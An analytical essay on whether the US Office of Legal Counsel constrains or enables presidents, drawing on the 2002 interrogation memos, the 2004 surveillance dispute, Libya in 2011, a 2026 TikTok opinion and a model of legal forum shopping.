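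Morrison answers that OLC has its own standards. Its lawyers must give their best view of the law, they follow the office's earlier opinions, and presidents almost never overrule them. He acknowledges that this best view may protect presidential power more than an outsider's would, because OLC gives particular weight to executive-branch precedents. He also accepts that a president may favour some approaches to interpreting the Constitution over others. Ackerman thinks this second concession defeats the argument, because a president could choose an approach under which nearly everything he wants is lawful, and OLC's lawyers could then approve it while sincerely applying the best-view standard. Morrison left this question for later work, and it is probably the most serious gap in his position.

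Precedent also constrains OLC less than one might expect. By Morrison's own figures, OLC overruled or substantially modified its earlier decisions in more than 5 per cent of the opinions he examined. Its April 2026 opinion against the Presidential Records Act is a recent example. In 1978 an OLC official told Congress that the bill's subject was "well within the province of Congress", according to Just Security. OLC later advised the White House several times on applying the Act, including during the first Trump administration, as Lawfare notes. Point of Order adds that the historical precedents behind the new opinion include disputes over the records of departments and agencies, which have little bearing on who owns a president's own papers. One reversal can't show how often OLC abandons precedent under pressure, but this is the kind of case Ackerman warned about.

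Morrison saw Libya as a counterexample to Ackerman's argument that nobody could rely on the Office of Legal Counsel (OLC) to say no on a question of presidential power that mattered a great deal to the White House. If the press reports were right, OLC did say no on Libya. Ackerman, who had wanted to abolish the office, attacked President Obama in the New York Times for departing from a legal process that the executive branch had developed over 75 years. Morrison welcomed this as a defence of OLC.

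But the same reports weaken Morrison's case, because they described Obama treating OLC's view as one opinion among several. Posner says the episode confirmed, unusually quickly, Ackerman's claim that a president can get around OLC by asking other lawyers. Apparently OLC's lawyers were willing to refuse, but their refusal didn't bind the president.

### Goldsmith, Posner and Vermeule

Jack Goldsmith, who headed OLC for nine months under George W. Bush, argues that the office can hold a president back, and his own conduct is the best evidence for this view. He withdrew opinions on interrogation that he thought indefensible. He, the attorney general and the deputy attorney general also refused to certify a warrantless surveillance programme as lawful. The White House agreed to change the programme only after nearly all the Justice Department's leaders had prepared to resign.

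Ackerman replies that Goldsmith left under pressure from the White House and that OLC then went on approving waterboarding in more modest language. The surveillance case also depended on the threatened resignations, so it doesn't show that a legal opinion alone would have been enough. Goldsmith himself places OLC's advice "inevitably, and uncomfortably, in between" a private lawyer's advice and a neutral ruling. In a later book he wrote that the Libya campaign had shown that legal checks on a president's unilateral use of force were "weak at best", especially for small operations without ground troops. He is more optimistic than Ackerman about law and the presidency in general, but their views on small wars are similar.

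Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule largely agree with Ackerman's description of OLC but don't share his alarm. In 2011 they called the office "Keeper of the Presidential Fig Leaf", meaning that its job was to justify the president's important policies legally. They thought that if OLC ever declined, the president should treat it as "just another adviser". Writing alone, Posner takes the milder position that OLC enables the president.

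Posner could find only four documented, unclassified cases in OLC's entire history in which it refused the executive on national security. They concerned the Geneva Conventions in Iraq, coercive interrogation, warrantless surveillance and Libya. Only the Geneva refusal lacks an obvious qualification, since OLC had first said yes on interrogation and surveillance, and Obama went ahead in Libya anyway. A refusal rate can't be calculated from these cases because outsiders don't know how many national security questions OLC has answered. Former OLC officials report many more refusals, still classified, that presidents obeyed. Posner doesn't doubt their sincerity but objects that it is impossible to argue with secret evidence.

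Posner's better evidence is a series of opinions on military interventions that Congress had not authorised. In 1992 OLC justified sending troops to Somalia by citing the president's power to protect Americans and their property abroad. In 1994 it approved a deployment to Haiti partly because Haiti's legitimate government consented and the risk of sustained fighting was negligible. In Posner's reading, that risk was not negligible in Bosnia a year later, but OLC held that the parties' consent was enough.

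When one legal ground stopped fitting the facts, executive-branch lawyers found another. Serbia didn't consent to the 1999 bombing, and a bill to authorise the campaign failed on a tied vote. The Office of Legal Counsel (OLC) instead found authority in a statute that funded the campaign after it began, although the War Powers Resolution said that funding statutes don't count as authorisation. OLC's published opinion dates from 2000, too late to affect the bombing. In 2011 OLC also approved the start of the Libya campaign, before it objected to continuing past the sixty-day limit.

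Posner still doesn't think this makes OLC a rubber stamp, because it wrote narrow justifications in the early cases and refused over Libya. He thinks it did so to protect its credibility. But Obama was able to ignore the refusal, and Posner sees no evidence that this hurt Obama politically.

Morrison cites the surveillance case in reply to Posner and Vermeule. He argues that if OLC existed only to provide legal cover, its head would never have refused to certify a programme that mattered so much to the White House. Posner responds that if OLC had approved the programme and courts had later punished the officials who ran it, the office would have lost the credibility that makes it useful. On this view, the refusal served the president's long-term interests.

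That may be true, but it makes the theory very hard to refute, because both approvals and refusals now count as enabling the president. The programme changed after the refusal, so the refusal constrained it, even if it also helped later presidents. Posner concedes that his theory and Goldsmith's both predict some refusals. Testing one theory against the other would require finding cases in which OLC's approval let a president do something that Congress would otherwise have stopped, and he doubts that anyone can identify them. He concludes that OLC may serve as "either a weak constraint or a weak enabler".

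### Asking the lawyers' clients

All four positions rely mainly on what lawyers wrote or remembered. For *Lawyering the Presidency*, Deborah Pearlstein instead asked the kind of officials those lawyers advised. She identified about 163 people who had held posts between 2001 and 2017 likely to involve decisions on military force, from cabinet secretaries to senior National Security Council staff. She left out anyone whose main job was to give legal advice. Thirty-eight took part, through an anonymous online questionnaire, an interview or both. Sixteen were Democrats, twelve were Republicans, and the rest were independents or gave no affiliation.

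Of the 28 Pearlstein respondents who answered the question, 27 felt that they should know or seek the lawyers' views before an operation. Officials from both the Bush and Obama administrations recalled lawyers taking part from the earliest stages, and one said that leaving them out meant a "100% chance" of trouble later in legal review. These accounts differ from those of sceptics, who had suggested that officials consult lawyers only when they expect a favourable answer, or only after they have made up their minds.

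More than half of the respondents had either been surprised by a lawyer's advice or heard a lawyer say no. The survey has no separate figure for refusals because the online questionnaire covered only surprise, and a lawyer can also surprise an official by permitting something. A few interviewees doubted that lawyers made much difference to major decisions, but even they recalled changing course because a lawyer had said no. Their examples were mostly modest, such as advice to do the same thing in a different way.

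The largest example was Obama's decision not to use force in Syria, which four officials independently brought up when Pearlstein asked whether a lawyer had ever said no. One of them said the lawyers "could never get to a place where that was legal". But the official called this one of the reasons the intervention didn't happen, so the law may not have been decisive.

The survey also shows that a count of OLC opinions can cover only a small part of the government's legal advice. Pearlstein asked officials which offices they would consult about whether an operation was constitutional, and let them choose more than one. Only 10 of their 57 choices were OLC, while 13 were lawyers in their own department or office. Many refusals probably happen in conversations with these in-house lawyers, which leave no opinion to count.

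Pearlstein doesn't claim that these results apply beyond the people who took part. She found participants through referrals, which she thought was the only way to reach such senior people, but referrals can bring in people who think alike. When the early respondents were mostly Democrats, she recruited more Republicans, and she sought out people whose public views differed from those she had already heard. She couldn't tell which way the remaining bias ran, because people who admire the law and people who think it hampers security policy might both want to talk. The results also stop in 2017, so they can't show whether officials under Trump felt the same duty to consult.

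Her more unusual finding is that lawyers can encourage action without stretching the law. To separate officials' own preferences from their lawyers' advice, she asked what they would want in 21 hypothetical operations, including whether the president should seek approval from Congress or the UN Security Council. Suppose an official would like Congress to vote before an air strike, and counsel advises that the president doesn't need a vote. The advice may be correct, but it gives the official less reason to insist on a vote, and the strike goes ahead without one. In a count of refusals, this would appear as an ordinary approval.

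Permissive legal advice can also take away an excuse for doing nothing. Officials who doubt that an operation is wise sometimes want a reason to avoid it that is easy to defend in public, such as a lack of legal authority. If the lawyers have already interpreted the president's powers broadly, these officials have to argue openly that the operation is a bad idea or go along with it.

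## How legal approval can enable unlawful conduct

Legal approval is most valuable to officials when the act they are considering may be a crime, because they can later tell a prosecutor that the government's own lawyers said it was lawful. The best-documented American case is a pair of opinions on interrogation that OLC signed on 1 August 2002. Much of what outsiders know about the drafting comes from *Investigation into the Office of Legal Counsel's Memoranda* (2009), a report by the Office of Professional Responsibility, which investigates misconduct by Justice Department lawyers. The record has gaps because most of the emails of John Yoo, the OLC deputy who led the drafting, no longer existed, and several White House and CIA lawyers refused interviews.

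### Who asked for the interrogation opinions

In late March 2002 the CIA took custody of Abu Zubaydah, whom it believed to be a senior al-Qaeda leader, after a raid in Pakistan. FBI agents questioned him first. They built rapport with him, and he identified the planner of the September 11 attacks from a photograph. CIA officers thought he was withholding information. Psychologists working for the agency proposed twelve harsher techniques, many of them from a course that trains American service members to withstand abuse by captors. The techniques included slapping, confinement in a small box, up to eleven days without sleep, and waterboarding, in which an interrogator pours water over a cloth on a bound prisoner's face to make him feel that he is drowning.

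A federal statute makes torture abroad a crime, and John Rizzo, the CIA's acting general counsel, said that agency staff feared prosecution. Bellinger, then the NSC's legal adviser, recalled that the CIA wanted the Justice Department to promise in advance not to prosecute. Michael Chertoff, head of the department's Criminal Division, flatly refused on 13 July. Yoo recalled that Attorney General John Ashcroft asked him whether the department could issue "advance pardons", and that he said it could not. That left a legal opinion as the best protection available.

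Few people saw the drafts. Yoo said Bellinger had told him not to involve the State Department, which excluded the lawyers who knew the treaty against torture best. Bellinger and Yoo were at odds because Yoo had left Bellinger out of other national security opinions. Ashcroft limited access within the Justice Department to six senior officials, including himself. A lawyer who had recently joined OLC did much of the drafting, partly because she had time. The FBI did hear about the plan, and its representative said the bureau would take no part in such interrogations even if they were legal. FBI agents stayed out of them, but the CIA went ahead.

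### How the lawyers narrowed the ban

The statute covers acts "specifically intended to inflict severe physical or mental pain or suffering" on a prisoner. It defines severe mental pain but not severe physical pain, so the lawyers had to supply a definition.

Their first draft used dictionary definitions, which suggested that severe pain is intense and hard to endure. In May, Yoo asked whether "severe" appeared in this sense elsewhere in federal law. His colleague found it in health benefits statutes, which list severe pain among the symptoms that would lead a reasonable person to suspect a medical emergency. In the final version, pain had to be as intense as that of "organ failure, impairment of bodily function, or even death" to count as severe.

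A statute that treats severe pain as a possible warning sign of danger to life doesn't imply that pain is severe only when life is in danger. A kidney stone, for example, can cause severe pain without threatening life. Patrick Philbin, the deputy who did the second review of the draft, objected that the test gave interrogators no useful guidance because no identifiable level of pain precedes organ failure, but Yoo kept the test.

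For mental pain, the lawyers required psychological harm lasting months or years. They also read the intent requirement narrowly, so that an interrogator who knew severe pain would result might not be guilty unless causing it was his "precise objective". A sincere belief that his conduct was lawful would also clear him, even if the belief was unreasonable. Chertoff told Yoo that this might be correct in law school but that he wouldn't want to defend a case before a jury on that basis.

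As late as 15 July, Yoo planned a footnote saying that the opinion did not address criminal defences or the president's powers as commander in chief. The next day he met Alberto Gonzales, the White House counsel. He and his colleague then began new sections arguing that the Constitution might bar prosecutions over interrogations ordered under the president's war powers, and that necessity or self-defence could excuse an interrogator who had broken the statute. In her notes, the colleague called self-defence "wholly implausible" because the threatened harm has to be imminent, though she later said that she had resolved her doubts.

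Philbin wanted both sections removed. He recalled Yoo answering, "They want it in there." Yoo told investigators that OLC's own lawyers had felt something was missing, and Rizzo said the CIA hadn't asked for the additions. The Office of Professional Responsibility thought it likely that somebody at the White House meeting had asked for them, perhaps because Chertoff had refused to promise immunity. If so, the new sections were a substitute for that promise.

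A prosecutor who accepted the Office of Legal Counsel's finished opinion, *Standards of Conduct for Interrogation under 18 U.S.C. §§ 2340–2340A* (2002), would have had to overcome all its arguments. Even weak arguments offer a lot of protection when a defendant needs only one to work. Suppose there were four, on severity, intent, presidential power and defences, each with an independent one-in-three chance of success. The prosecutor would win only if all four failed, which would happen about 20 per cent of the time ((2/3)⁴).

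### How waterboarding stayed approved

OLC's second opinion, which was classified, applied this reasoning to ten techniques for use on Abu Zubaydah. Its lawyers accepted that waterboarding amounts to a threat of imminent death, one of the causes of severe mental pain that the statute lists. They approved it anyway, because the CIA expected no prolonged mental harm. The evidence for this came largely from service members who had gone through the training course. But trainees know that the course will end, and the course manual, which OLC had in its files, told instructors to back off when a student was coping badly, to avoid producing "learned helplessness".

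Jack Goldsmith, who took over the Office of Legal Counsel (OLC) in October 2003, withdrew a related opinion on military interrogation. He also withdrew the unclassified 2002 opinion after the press obtained it in June 2004. On 22 June the administration publicly distanced itself from the 2002 opinion. Gonzales told reporters that some of its discussion was unnecessary, and Deputy Attorney General James Comey said, "We're scrubbing the whole thing." In December OLC's acting head, Daniel Levin, published a replacement, *Legal Standards Applicable Under 18 U.S.C. §§ 2340-2340A*, which opens by calling torture abhorrent to American law and values. Levin dropped the comparison with organ failure and the sections on presidential power and defences. However, he wrote in a footnote that OLC had reviewed its earlier opinions on the treatment of detainees and would have reached the same conclusions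 under the new standard.

The 2004 withdrawal changed OLC's legal theory far more than it changed what the CIA was allowed to do. The approval of waterboarding could survive because it had never depended much on defining severe pain by comparison with organ failure. In 2002 the lawyers had concluded that waterboarding caused no physical pain and no lasting mental harm. If both claims were true, it would be lawful even if much milder pain counted as severe. After a period of case-by-case approvals, Steven Bradbury, then OLC's principal deputy, signed two opinions on 10 May 2005 that found the CIA's techniques lawful, first individually and then in combination. Only in January 2009 did President Obama forbid officials to rely on any of the interpretations of interrogation law that the Justice Department had issued under Bush after September 11.

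### When advice becomes permission

Nobody was tried for interrogations that stayed within OLC's approvals. In the Detainee Treatment Act of 2005, Congress gave American personnel a defence if the government had authorised an interrogation practice and determined it to be lawful. They had to show that they didn't know the practice was unlawful and that a person of ordinary sense wouldn't have known. Good-faith reliance on a lawyer's advice was to be an important factor. In 2006 Congress extended the defence to war-crimes prosecutions for conduct as far back as September 11, 2001. Attorney General Eric Holder announced in 2009 that the Justice Department would not prosecute officials who had acted in good faith within its legal guidance. A criminal inquiry into other cases, including two deaths in custody, ended in 2012 without charges.

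Goldsmith had described the danger in a 2007 memoir, which the Office of Professional Responsibility quotes. OLC's authority to interpret criminal law, he wrote, lets it hand out what is effectively "an advance pardon" for acts at the edges of vague statutes. The argument that such protection turns advice into permission has these steps:

1. Fear of prosecution is one reason officials don't commit serious crimes.
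2. Prosecutors are unlikely to charge somebody who followed the Justice Department's own written reading of a statute, and juries are unlikely to convict.
3. A written approval therefore removes much of the fear, even if the lawyers have misread the statute.
4. The sponsor chooses when to ask, supplies the facts and can press the lawyers for an answer, while nobody has to argue the other side.
5. Lawyers who approve unlawful conduct seldom suffer for it.
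6. A determined sponsor can therefore often obtain practical permission to do what a statute forbids, although no statute gives OLC the power to grant it.

The CIA's behaviour fits the first three steps. It asked for immunity, and when OLC orally approved some techniques in July 2002, it asked for written approval. But fear of prosecution may not have held everyone back. The Justice Department's inspector general found signs that interrogators had used harsh techniques on Abu Zubaydah before OLC approved them.

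Bellinger concluded that Yoo was under "pretty significant pressure" to find an answer that would justify the programme. Yoo didn't recall any time pressure until near the end.

What happened to the lawyers supports the fifth. The Office of Professional Responsibility found that Yoo had committed intentional misconduct and that Jay Bybee, the head of OLC who signed the opinions, had acted recklessly. David Margolis, a career official who had the final say, criticised the two men's judgment but overruled both findings in his *Memorandum of Decision Regarding the Objections to the Findings of Professional Misconduct* (2010). Truthout's *DOJ Report on Torture Memo* reported that the department therefore did not refer Yoo or Bybee, by then a federal appeals judge, to the state bars that could have disbarred them.

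Defenders of the protection reply that officials must be able to rely on advice given in good faith. An interrogator isn't a constitutional lawyer, and if the government tells him that an act is lawful and then jails him for it, it has trapped him. American courts already recognise a narrow defence for people whom officials mislead about the law. Without some protection, careful officers would refuse lawful orders that seemed close to unlawful. Others would stop asking for advice, because a request would only prove that they had seen the problem, and lawyers would then lose the chance to stop unlawful conduct.

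Reliance on legal advice is a strong defense for the interrogator. It is much weaker for an official who requests an opinion with its conclusion already decided, and it does not protect a lawyer who writes one dishonestly. The government could protect people who relied on bad advice and still punish those who demanded or wrote it. In this case it punished neither group, so those responsible for the permission faced few consequences.

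Good faith is also hard to judge from the outside. The CIA's request for immunity could have come from people anxious to obey the law or from people who suspected they were about to break it. Philbin thought the section on defences might itself put readers on notice, since it "suggests that maybe there is something wrong".

### The best view or a defensible one

In December 2004, nineteen former lawyers from the Office of Legal Counsel (OLC) published principles for the office. They rejected the "advocacy model", in which lawyers look for merely plausible arguments for what the client wants to do. They also warned OLC against treating an act as lawful because a court was unlikely to condemn it. Under OLC's own 2010 best-practices memo, its lawyers must give their best view of the law even when it hinders the administration's aims.

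Robert Bauer, a White House counsel under Obama, thinks this asks too much in a national security crisis. In *The National Security Lawyer, In Crisis* (2018), he discusses two cases that most people now forgive. In 1940 President Roosevelt wanted to send destroyers to Britain in exchange for military bases, and Attorney General Robert Jackson wrote that the law clearly allowed it. Bauer calls Jackson's position "fundamentally preposterous". In 1962 State Department lawyers found legal grounds for President Kennedy's naval quarantine of Cuba after the policy had largely taken shape. Bauer sees no sign that either president would have yielded to a better reading of the law.

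Bauer also doubts that a single best view always exists. Where one does, it may be only slightly better than the alternatives, and lawyers who argue about it may really be arguing about policy. Yet once somebody has labelled one reading the best, a president suffers politically for choosing another reasonable one. Bauer would let lawyers in a crisis offer any reasonable reading they hold in good faith. The White House counsel would usually lead the work, and the government would have to tell the public who gave the advice and what legal position it adopted. Lawyers would no longer need to pretend, as Jackson did, that a strained argument was obvious.

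Mary DeRosa, who was the NSC's legal adviser under Obama, defends the stricter standard in *National Security Lawyering* (2018). She agrees with Bauer that lawyers should work closely with policymakers, but thinks they can do so without abandoning the best view of the law. She calls the best view a "regulative ideal", a goal that guides lawyers' work even when they can't be sure they have reached it. If lawyers need only find an available argument, they have little to guide them except what their clients want. A company may decide how much legal risk to take, but the Constitution requires a president to execute the laws faithfully, which DeRosa takes to mean trying to interpret them correctly.

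Her practical objections to Bauer's proposal are probably the strongest. He doesn't define a crisis, and most issues feel like one to people who work on national security. His main safeguard is publicity, which the president would control, and most disclosures of secret legal advice since 2001 have come from leaks.

DeRosa nevertheless concedes that Jackson and the Cuba lawyers acted appropriately. This concession is awkward because, in the gravest cases, they broke the rule she defends. She answers that a president may sometimes need to depart from the best view but should have to accept the criticism that follows, because the prospect of it keeps such departures rare.

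The interrogation opinions give each of them some support. Several officials who reviewed the 2002 drafts already applied something like Bauer's standard. Philbin disliked whole sections but told Bybee that signing was "permissible". Ashcroft's adviser, Adam Ciongoli, recalled that he and the attorney general had found the position on waterboarding aggressive but defensible. These reviewers asked whether they could defend the opinion, which is a much easier question than whether it was right. As DeRosa predicts, they had trouble telling an available argument from a bad one.

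Bauer can reply that his standard excludes these opinions, since it requires professional quality and Goldsmith thought they weren't "even in the ballpark". Publicity also worked, since the unclassified opinion stood for 22 months in secret but was withdrawn within weeks of being leaked. But the administration that wrote it would hardly have released it voluntarily.

A written standard requiring lawyers to give their best view of the law does not guarantee that legal review will prevent unlawful conduct. On 10 May 2005, Steven Bradbury of the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel signed two opinions concluding that the CIA's interrogation techniques were still lawful. Six days later, he sent the office's lawyers a memo telling them to give candid and independent advice, even when policymakers would dislike it.

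Government lawyers' best view of the law does not bind a president who prefers another view, as Goldsmith observes of Obama and Libya in *Executive Branch Crisis Lawyering*. DeRosa puts some of her trust in the Lawyers Group, whose members can support one another when their advice is unwelcome. She notes that in its early years the Bush White House largely replaced the group with a smaller "War Council". Hathaway thinks that even at its best the group was inadequate to protect the rule of law.

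### When lawyers suggest another way

Under OLC's 2010 memo, its lawyers should also recommend lawful alternatives when they find a proposal unlawful. Dawn Johnsen, a former acting head of the office whom DeRosa cites, argues that officials would avoid an OLC they saw as needlessly negative. Goldsmith wrote that he had never said no to a superior without trying to find a lawful way to achieve the same goal.

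An alternative suggested by legal reviewers constrains the sponsor only if it changes the act itself. In July 2002, suggestions from the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (OLC) seem to have both constrained the CIA and helped it.

Yoo told Rizzo that OLC's approval would take longer if the programme included a certain technique, whose name the government has blacked out, and asked how important that technique was. The CIA's psychologists had proposed twelve techniques, and OLC's classified opinion covered ten. If the CIA gave one up to get a quicker answer, the review constrained the programme, but dropping the technique also helped the CIA get earlier approval for the rest, including waterboarding.

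Yoo also wrote to Rizzo on 13 July that interrogators could show good faith by surveying the professional literature, consulting experts or drawing on past experience. Within two weeks the CIA had sent OLC a psychological assessment of Abu Zubaydah and reports that the techniques had done trainees no lasting harm. OLC's lawyers had in effect told the CIA what evidence would protect it, and they then cited such evidence in the classified opinion as proof of the interrogators' good faith. Honest research could still have constrained the CIA if the experts had warned of lasting damage, but the agency chose which experts to ask.

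Legal review can also come too late to change a plan. Harold Koh, later the State Department's legal adviser, used the term "lock-in" for the problem that government lawyers may feel forced to justify a course of action once the government has committed itself to it. A lawyer who first hears about a plan at that stage may only be able to suggest a better argument for it.

### A test case: TikTok on government phones

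OLC's 2026 opinion on TikTok is a milder test of the best-view standard, and its reasoning is public. In December 2022 Congress banned from federal devices "the social networking service TikTok" and any successor "developed or provided by" its Chinese parent, ByteDance, or by "an entity owned by" ByteDance. Under a separate 2024 law, the app faced a nationwide ban unless ByteDance gave up control. In January 2026 a joint venture with mostly American owners took over the American version, and ByteDance kept a 19.9 per cent stake.

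When a deputy White House counsel asked whether federal employees could now use TikTok on their work phones, the Office of Legal Counsel's *Application of the No TikTok on Government Devices Act* (2026) concluded that they could. First, the lawyers argue that the ban covers only versions of TikTok that ByteDance, or a company it owns, develops or provides. They base this on the words around the name in the Act, and argue that Congress can't have meant every app called TikTok, since the ban would then cover a copycat with no link to China. Second, they conclude that ByteDance neither provides nor developed the current version, because a joint venture runs it and is retraining its recommendation algorithm. Third, they read "owned" to mean a controlling stake, which ByteDance no longer has.

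The third step is fairly persuasive, although Techdirt's *Government Lawyers Say Trump Admin Can Use TikTok Again* ridiculed it. Few people would say that an investor with a fifth of a company's shares owns the company, and the lawyers also point out that the 2024 law allows foreign stakes below 20 per cent. But Congress wrote "owned or controlled" in that law, which suggests that the two words have different meanings, and OLC quotes the phrase without addressing this objection.

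The second step is weaker. OLC's own summary describes the algorithm as "originally developed by ByteDance", and retraining or updating software doesn't change who first developed it. Techdirt adds that users never had to download a new app, which makes the current one look very much like a successor. The lawyers give the point only a few sentences, though the ban would still apply if they were wrong.

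The opinion looks like best-view work. The lawyers who wrote it call their reading the best one, answer two counterarguments and admit that one comparison between the statutes "could point in either direction". But it is hard to believe that lawyers with no stake in the answer would have passed so quickly over who developed the app. The opinion also takes its facts about data security from a letter by the joint venture's general counsel and cites no independent assessment by a security agency. This was risky, because its lawyers accept that different facts could call their reading of "owned" into question.

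*DOJ clears TikTok for federal employees as Trump Cabinet joins app* (2026) reported that, within a week of the OLC opinion, the White House expected most cabinet members to open official accounts. OLC had stressed that agencies remained free to keep the app off their devices, but on 10 August the White House budget director withdrew the government-wide guidance that had enforced the ban. *Rescission of M-23-13* (Vought, 2026) cited the opinion as the only reason. A lawyer quoted in *TikTok can be on government phones. Managing it comes next* (2026), from the privacy group EPIC, saw "very little benefit for very high risk". OLC had not tried to answer the policy question of whether the benefit justified the risk.

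OLC published its reasoning, as Bauer would want, but only after the White House had acted on it. Its lawyers first advised on the question on 3 February and accepted the company's assurances on 10 March. The White House then told agencies that employees could download the app. The written opinion followed on 16 July. By then, reversing the advice would have meant telling employees to delete the app.

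## What happens after the lawyers refuse

A president who gets an unwelcome answer from government lawyers can change the plan, overrule the lawyers or ask different ones. In 2004 the Justice Department refused to certify part of a secret surveillance programme. In 2011 the Office of Legal Counsel and the Pentagon's general counsel objected to continuing the air campaign in Libya. Since September 2025 the US military has been killing people on boats that it says carry drugs, reportedly over the objection of a senior military lawyer.

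| Dispute | Who refused | Who could overrule them | What they threatened | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surveillance, 2004 | Attorney general, his deputy and the head of OLC | The president | To resign together, along with the FBI director | Bulk collection of internet records stopped for 110 days, then resumed under a court order |
| Libya, 2011 | Acting head of OLC and the Pentagon's general counsel | The president | Nothing that is publicly known | Nothing visible |
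| Boat strikes, 2025 | Reportedly, the senior lawyer at the regional command | OLC and senior Pentagon officials | Nothing that is publicly known | Nothing visible |

### The surveillance programme in 2004

Much of what is publicly known about the first dispute comes from a July 2009 joint report by the inspectors general of five agencies. In October 2001 President George W. Bush had allowed the National Security Agency (NSA) to intercept some international calls and emails without the court orders that the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act requires. The agency also collected metadata (records of who contacted whom and when) in bulk. Bush renewed the programme about every 45 days, and each time the attorney general signed to certify that it was lawful.

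For more than a year and a half, the only OLC lawyer with access to the programme was John Yoo, who also led the drafting of the interrogation memos. The Justice Department's inspector general called this reliance on one lawyer "extraordinary and inappropriate". When Patrick Philbin took over the work in 2003, he noticed that Yoo had left out a provision of the surveillance act that permits surveillance without a warrant for 15 days after Congress declares war. The provision suggests that Congress meant the act to apply in wartime, but Yoo's opinions depended on the assumption that it did not.

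Philbin and Jack Goldsmith, the new head of OLC, concluded that they could not defend part of the programme, mainly the bulk collection of internet metadata. James Comey, the deputy attorney general, agreed. In early March 2004 Attorney General John Ashcroft went into hospital and Comey took over his powers. Comey then told the White House he would not sign the renewal due on 11 March.

On the evening of 10 March the White House counsel, Alberto Gonzales, and Bush's chief of staff, Andrew Card, went to Ashcroft's hospital room to ask him to sign instead. Ashcroft refused and reminded them that Comey was now the acting attorney general. The next day Bush renewed the programme anyway, with Gonzales's signature in place of the attorney general's.

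The refusal had stopped nothing by the time the people who had refused prepared to resign. Robert Mueller, the director of the FBI, drafted a letter saying he would resign if the president ordered the bureau to keep taking part without further legal advice from the attorney general. Comey and Goldsmith were also ready to resign. Bush met Comey and Mueller separately on 12 March and told Mueller to work with Comey on the legal problems so that the FBI could stay in the programme.

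The White House never conceded the legal argument. On 16 March Gonzales wrote to Comey that the president had "addressed definitively for the Executive Branch" what the law meant. The next day Bush decided to change the programme, and on 26 March the NSA stopped collecting internet metadata in bulk. The lawyers' reasoning had been available to him for more than a week by then. The new factor was that he might lose the leaders of the Justice Department and the FBI in an election year, over a programme he could not discuss in public.

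The programme changed less than the dispute over it might suggest. In May 2004 Goldsmith signed a new opinion that found the remaining programme lawful, relying on Congress's 2001 authorisation of force. In July a judge on the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which hears the government's surveillance requests in secret, approved bulk collection of internet metadata under a statute written for devices that record the numbers a telephone dials. A draft history by the NSA's inspector general, which Edward Snowden leaked in 2013, described the agency's authority as essentially unchanged, except that the court specified which data links it could use and limited who could see the results. In 2006 the court approved the bulk collection of phone records as well.

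The refusal therefore constrained the programme completely for 110 days and only partly afterwards. It moved the programme from the president's own assertion of authority to a judge's order with conditions, which gives some support to the view that in-house lawyers bind power. But the conditions did not work well. The same court later found that nearly every record the NSA had gathered under the internet order included some data it had no authority to collect. In 2015 a federal appeals court ruled that the statute behind the phone programme had never authorised bulk collection. For most of a decade, secret court approval had made both programmes easier to defend than Yoo's opinions had.

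### Libya in 2011

Nobody is known to have threatened to resign over Libya. An American-led air campaign against Muammar Gaddafi's forces began in March 2011, and the War Powers Resolution's sixty-day limit expired on 20 May. According to the New York Times, Caroline Krass, the acting head of OLC, and Jeh Johnson, the Pentagon's general counsel, told the White House that the American role amounted to "hostilities". They believed President Obama had to end or scale back that role unless Congress approved it. Harold Koh, the State Department's legal adviser, and Robert Bauer, the White House counsel, thought Obama could continue it unchanged without approval. Bauer later argued for a looser standard of legal advice in a crisis.

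OLC would normally have collected the other departments' views and then decided the question, but this time the White House collected them. Ingber (2017), in *The Obama War Powers Legacy and the Internal Forces That Entrench Executive Power*, singles out Morrison's worry that, if the press reports were right, OLC's opinion had reached the president as "just one perspective". An OLC opinion presented that way has no special force, and Obama could choose Koh's opinion without formally overruling anyone.

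Koh defended the choice before a Senate committee in June. He argued that the statute does not define "hostilities" and that the campaign did not amount to them, because its aims and means were limited, American forces were in little danger and the fighting was unlikely to escalate. Many lawyers found this strained for a campaign that included missile strikes from American drones. But Koh's support was unusually useful to Obama, because he had spent much of his academic career criticising presidents for going to war without Congress.

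Krass and Johnson seem to have had no effective threat to make. The campaign and the legal argument were both public, so a resignation would have exposed no secret. Congress could have taken up their objection, but on 24 June the House of Representatives rejected both a resolution authorising the campaign and a bill to cut off much of its funding. American aircraft kept flying until NATO ended the operation in October.

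Ingber notes that Johnson's advice could have reflected the Pentagon's policy preferences as much as Koh's reflected the State Department's. Robert Gates, the defence secretary, had been openly sceptical about intervening. If each lawyer leaned towards what his department wanted, Obama was choosing between policies when he chose between their legal opinions.

### Forum shopping

Choosing whichever of several lawyers will approve is called forum shopping, after the practice of filing a lawsuit in the court that looks friendliest. *The Law Presidents Make* (Renan, 2017) explains why presidents now have so many lawyers to choose from. Renan, a law professor who had worked at OLC under Obama, thinks the office fit its familiar image, a court-like body issuing binding written opinions, only for a short period after Watergate.

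President Carter needed to rebuild trust in the presidency, so he and his attorney general, Griffin Bell, gave OLC a good deal of independence. In Renan's terms, Carter gave up control at the "retail" level, over the answer to any particular legal question, and gained credibility at the "wholesale" level. This bargain became less attractive to his successors. Presidents came to rely more on contested readings of old statutes to carry out their policies, so an unfavorable answer to a single legal question hurt them more. OLC's opinions after September 11 damaged its reputation, which made its approval less valuable. Courts and Congress also began to force the release of formal opinions, which gave presidents a reason not to ask for them.

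The result is what Renan calls "porous legalism". Lawyers from many agencies with overlapping responsibilities work informally with policy staff to develop legal positions, under White House direction. The Office of Legal Counsel (OLC) usually takes part but is "no longer the decider".

A sponsor who can ask more lawyers is more likely to get an approval, even if the proposal is no more lawful and the lawyers are no more lenient. Suppose each of k lawyers would approve a proposal with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that all of them refuse is (1−p)^k, so the chance of at least one approval is 1−(1−p)^k. If p is 0.3, the chance of approval is 30 per cent with one lawyer, 51 per cent with two and 76 per cent with four.

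If the same four lawyers all had to agree, the chance of approval would be p^k, or less than 1 per cent. So it matters a great deal whether the White House treats disagreement among the lawyers as a refusal or chooses the opinion it prefers. The Lawyers Group's custom of working by consensus encourages the first, while Obama did the second on Libya.

Real lawyers do not decide independently, which can help or hurt the sponsor. Government lawyers read the same statutes and earlier opinions, so an argument that looks weak to one will often look weak to the rest. If all four always gave the same answer, the sponsor's chance of getting an approval would stay at 30 per cent. If they all gave the same answer half the time and decided independently the other half, it would be 53 per cent (0.5 × 30 + 0.5 × 76).

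But they also work for the same president and usually know what he wants. A lawyer who expects the White House to find somebody more obliging may prefer to approve with conditions and keep some influence. If this incentive raised each lawyer's chance of approving from 30 per cent to 50, four independent lawyers would produce at least one approval 94 per cent of the time. The sponsor may not need to choose lawyers at random either, because people who have worked together for years know who is likely to say yes, and asking that one lawyer then gives a better chance of approval than asking four at random.

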